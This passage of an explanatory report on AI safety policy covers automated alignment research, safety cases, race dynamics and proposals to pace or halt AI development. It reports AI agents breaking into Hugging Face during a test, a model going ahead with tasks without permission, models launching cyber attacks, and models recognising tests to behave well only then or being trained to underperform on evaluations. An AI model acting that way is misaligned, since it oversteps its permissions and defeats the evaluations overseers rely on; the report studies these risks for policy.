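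Researchers cannot safely find such mistakes by trial and error, so Bowkis and colleagues look for ways to make automated researchers reliable from the start. Developers could train these systems on problems that people can check, then rely on their skills carrying over to harder problems, or divide a difficult judgement into smaller parts that people can check. Neither method yet works reliably for these problems, and after dividing a judgement, people would still need a way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

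The best reply is that human research has many of the same weaknesses, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. People working without AI would also have far too little time during an intelligence explosion. Automated research could still be better than human research alone, especially for problems with clear tests, such as those Chen and colleagues chose.

Even automated safety research could fall behind, though. Five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours if each model takes half an hour. If the fault appeared only during long tasks, so that each experiment took three days, the same search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Automated researchers could keep up with a fast explosion on problems they can test quickly, but developers would need to slow down for the rest, at least until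 they had good reason to trust the AI's judgement.

### How would anyone know?

All four approaches require evidence that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Companies in other industries often present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the development of advanced AI as well as its deployment. Covering development matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

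A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, it might argue that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff would stop them in time if they did. Reviewers can look for weak evidence or missing risks. If one of the smaller claims proves false, as the claim about internet access would have at OpenAI in May 2026, the developer has a clear reason to stop until it can make a new case.

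OpenAI moved towards this approach after the Hugging Face attack. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases a long-term aim, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes them harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

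The guidelines ask developers to check that training does not reward cheating, to measure how well the model is aligned and to record objections before a run begins. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts that they would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that developers can list the risks they know about and still miss others.

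According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, and its stricter requirements were slowing new model releases. Around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. This comes close to putting safety before capability, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains from step-by-step reasoning.

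The quality of a safety case depends on the tests behind it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) points out that even a model that passes may fail later, because users may ask questions the testers did not think of or build other software around the model. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when its models' cyber attacks revealed more severe misalignment than its checks before release had shown. The company has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules when it cannot succeed within them.

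Test results become even less informative if a model can recognise a test. Suppose developers think a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe model fails it 90% of the time unless it recognises the test. If the model can't recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to about 9%. But if an unsafe model would recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 45%. More tests of the same kind would add little information, because the model would probably recognise those too.

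A model may recognise a test without intending to deceive anyone, because it may have learned in training that certain kinds of question call for careful answers. Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, since the model may attack a real computer that it believes is part of the exercise.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers measure how often models recognise tests and stop training if the rate exceeds a set level. They also recommend hiding models' written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach models to hide their thoughts. In their experiment with Sonnet and Opus, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested. These checks work best when a model writes down that it suspects a test. If it recognises tests without mentioning them, developers may see fewer comments about being tested and wrongly conclude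 that their tests have become more realistic.

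## What if not everyone waits?

A rule of safety before capability has to bind every developer, because one that ignores it could cause the harm the others are waiting to avoid. Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing such risks by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs cooperation from most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money for a particular task.

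Yudkowsky thought strategies that need everyone's cooperation were unworkable, and those that need a majority's usually took decades. He preferred local strategies, since raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing politics worldwide.

How many developers must follow the rule depends on what a single unsafe AI could do and whether safe AIs could stop it. If safe AIs could contain it, most developers following the rule would be enough. If the first highly capable system could stop anyone from building an unsafe one later, only that first system would have to be safe. But if one unsafe system could cause a global catastrophe and no safe system could prevent people from building it, every developer would have to follow the rule forever. Yudkowsky compared this case to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs is sure to turn up eventually. A developer that stopped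 at a safe level would then achieve little by doing so, because its AI would be too weak to protect anyone from a stronger one.

Few companies can currently afford to train a leading model, so few have to agree. If each of five developers independently has a 98% chance of following the rule, the chance that all five do is about 90%. With 50 developers, it is 36%. The rule gets harder to keep as AI becomes cheaper to build, so it is more realistic as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

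### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can make a disaster likely even though no team wants one. In the paper's model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team whose ability minus its safety level is highest builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster.

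Each team in the model values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know that their abilities are 0.75 and 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.15. The weaker team can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.35, which gives it almost a 35% chance of success instead of none. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.25, where the weaker team could overtake it only by abandoning safety altogether. The stronger team then wins, but with a 75% chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, the stronger team could keep its safety at 0.5, because the weaker team would no longer think winning was worth so much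 danger.

The table shows the chance of disaster at the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation uses the model's formulas and assumes that each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
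| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams generally raises the risk in these cases. When no team knows any abilities, a team among five wins only one race in five, so the danger it adds by cutting safety matters only one time in five. But the cut improves its chances of winning as much as it would against a single rival. The exception is when ability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. Then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

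The race is also more dangerous when teams know about their own and each other's abilities than when they know nothing. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or to cut corners if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard.

The model simplifies the race by assuming that each team makes one choice, that full safety is always available, and that nobody can stop the race. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objects that teams may need some safety for their systems to work. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which went ahead with tasks without permission, fits this objection, since customers do not want a system that does that. But customers give developers no reason to fix a fault that nobody can see yet.

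An agreement could help all the teams, but each would be tempted to break it. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 do not know their abilities and agree on full safety. Each then has a 50% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 25% at the equilibrium without an agreement. If one secretly lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of success rises to 54%, its rival's falls to 32%, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 14% (by calculation). The teams therefore need to check each other's safety, and sharing information about it helps them keep the agreement. Sharing information about their abilities without an agreement may only make them race harder.

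### Getting there first

A developer that expects its rivals to build dangerous AI regardless may try to build a safe one first. It could use the time its lead gives it for safety work, then use its AI to protect the world from less careful developers. Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI took this approach. The approach is attractive because it is a local strategy, meaning that nobody else has to agree to it.

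But the lead has to last longer than the remaining safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese developers are usually no more than six to 12 months behind them. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, many of the best waiting times are longer than either gap. For example, with a risk that starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years.

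An intelligence explosion would increase the leader's advantage in capability, but it would not give people more time to think. If AI did safety research ten times as fast as people, it could do two and a half years of that research during a three-month lead, but the developer would be relying on automated safety research before knowing whether to trust it.

The strategy also requires the leader to slow down once it is ahead, to prevent rivals from stealing its model, and to have a way to stop them afterwards. An AI that could stop every other developer would give its owner a decisive lead, which is one of the dangers people want to avoid. If several developers each believe they are the careful one, they all race to get ahead.

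In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals want to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

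Amodei admits that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to better practices and one to superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices are far from adequate. Amodei also defends a version of getting there first between countries, saying that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI before democracies do.

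### Stopping or slowing everyone

Other proposals would make all developers stop. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of AI training runs and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

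US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and impose criminal penalties on developers whose systems break the law.

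A more moderate group wants AI development to continue at a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, gave this idea a name, which Amodei adopted two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

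Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so simple that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues for pausing only once there is a capable system to study.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors have at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, partly because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be illegal. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

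Chan and colleagues propose similar measures to governments. Auditors would work inside leading companies, which would have to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their AI is improving and how they divide their research spending. Governments could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow, monitor the riskiest experiments and prepare ways to shut them down. International agreements would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind, if the tools for checking compliance are ready in time. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that Chan and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, so the scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them did not commit their employers to these proposals.

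Developers would give up less under pacing than under a halt, so more of them may accept pacing. But it protects people less if a later system turns out to be uncontrollable. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", but Mowshowitz points out that these are separate objections. If a halt is undesirable only because China would continue, it would be a good idea once China agreed. Amodei also argues that a halt would delay AI's benefits and that developers can build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes they can.

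### Measuring and evading a speed limit

The simplest speed limit is a compulsory wait between generations of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes Amodei's version, in which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Both versions make exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow the chain reaction.

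If each generation takes three months to train, a 14-day wait adds 15% to the time per generation, and a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. If AI cut training to two days, even the 14-day wait would make each generation take eight times as long. The rule therefore slows progress most when training is fast. It also sets a legal minimum on the time per generation, which would prevent the runaway growth that Ord proved possible when that time can shrink towards zero.

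But a mandatory wait does not limit how much capability a developer gains in each round, so with a high enough r the gains could still grow very large. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

A developer could also get around the wait. If the wait applies only to significantly more powerful models, the developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones, or connect an older model to better scaffolding. It could also describe capability research as safety research. This would be hard to detect, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

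Governments could instead limit the growth of capability itself, but they would need to measure it accurately enough to enforce the limit. Suppose the law allowed companies to advance at twice the pace of early 2025. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was just under that limit, but other assumptions about the tests put it well below or well above. Even 11 weeks of access to the company's records would not have been enough to tell for certain whether Anthropic had broken the limit. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the official tests, or delay the final tuning until after the tests. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers, is quicker to calculate, but it has the weaknesses that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged.

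Computing power is easier to count because chips are physical objects in large buildings. Amodei considers, among other options, a cap on the computing power that companies use to develop more capable AI. But if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same chips can do over six times as much after a year. A software-only explosion can happen without any more chips, so the cap would have to fall over time or come with limits on algorithmic research, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips.

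Amodei prefers a different rule, which would bar companies from training or releasing a model above a set level of capability without adequate safeguards. This would make safety before capability a legal requirement. Nobody would have to measure speed, but regulators would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think nobody can yet do this reliably. They warn that companies might continue as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

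All these limits are easier to enforce with evaluators inside the companies, who could compare a firm's official reports with its training records. Mowshowitz writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything employees can see, to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep a more honest one for itself.

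### What companies have done

Companies have slowed some of their work, but they have also weakened promises when rivals threatened to get ahead. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, then dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This change fits the race model, in which a company loses the most by pausing when a rival is close behind. But several companies are also likely to be close together during an intelligence explosion, so the new policy may permit a pause only when competition is least dangerous.

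OpenAI has accepted larger interruptions. Besides shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says this had a "real competitive cost" and that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could improve security. These pauses followed failures, so they show that a company can stop after a visible problem, which is easier than stopping before one appears.

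On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work fell short. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, that over 100 more employees will follow, and that smaller research projects have continued.

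The delay is short compared with the acceleration. KSL notes that METR, which was still examining Anthropic when Amodei published his September essay, found that the company was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a year with a six-week halt to all progress would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. This shows how little a voluntary slowdown had changed by the autumn. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere, since a single company may be unwilling to slow down much until its rivals do.

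Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support for Amodei's September call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expected research to continue at much the same speed and thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse, but it would not slow a feedback loop inside a company. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

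### What governments have done

No government has limited how fast companies can develop AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. It could still help companies monitor each other, but a company that broke it would risk only its reputation.

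Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, oppose a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

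The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits what they may build, but they could use the dialogue to prepare limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and develop ways to verify compliance. Preparing early matters because inspectors would need tested methods before an explosion begins, and negotiators may have only months after that.

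### Reasons to oppose a slowdown

The most common objection is that cautious developers would lose their lead to reckless ones. Suppose American companies are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies, and waiting sets them back 90 days relative to their rivals with each new generation. The lead would be gone after two to four generations. This is an upper estimate of how fast the lead would shrink, because developers could continue other work during the wait, and rivals that learn by copying American models would have less to copy.

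Amodei's answer is to slow the rivals as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures could protect the lead, but they could also increase the enmity that makes racing so dangerous in the race model, and make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement. The objection that not everyone will wait is much stronger against a slowdown in one country than against an agreement that both countries can verify, though nobody has yet shown how to verify limits on software research.

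Another objection is that rules would protect the companies already at the top, which can afford lawyers and audits more easily than start-ups can. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Anthropic also had a large financial interest in the rules. It had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before Amodei's second essay.

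Anthropic's lobbying gives its critics some support. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, agrees with much of the essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and many people distrust the industry. Lawmakers could limit the advantage to incumbents by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models, though a start-up would still face the full cost of compliance once it caught up.

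A slowdown could also concentrate power in the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency with that power could favour particular companies or reserve the best systems for the government. Courts and published rules would reduce this danger, but an intelligence explosion might not leave enough time for them to work.

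This conflict is worse in the race model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. Merging into one project would end the fear of losing to a competitor, but it might also leave no competitor to restrain whoever controlled the project. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed under common safety standards, so that careful developers do not lose out. That would spread power more widely than a merger, but more developers would have to keep to the agreed standards.
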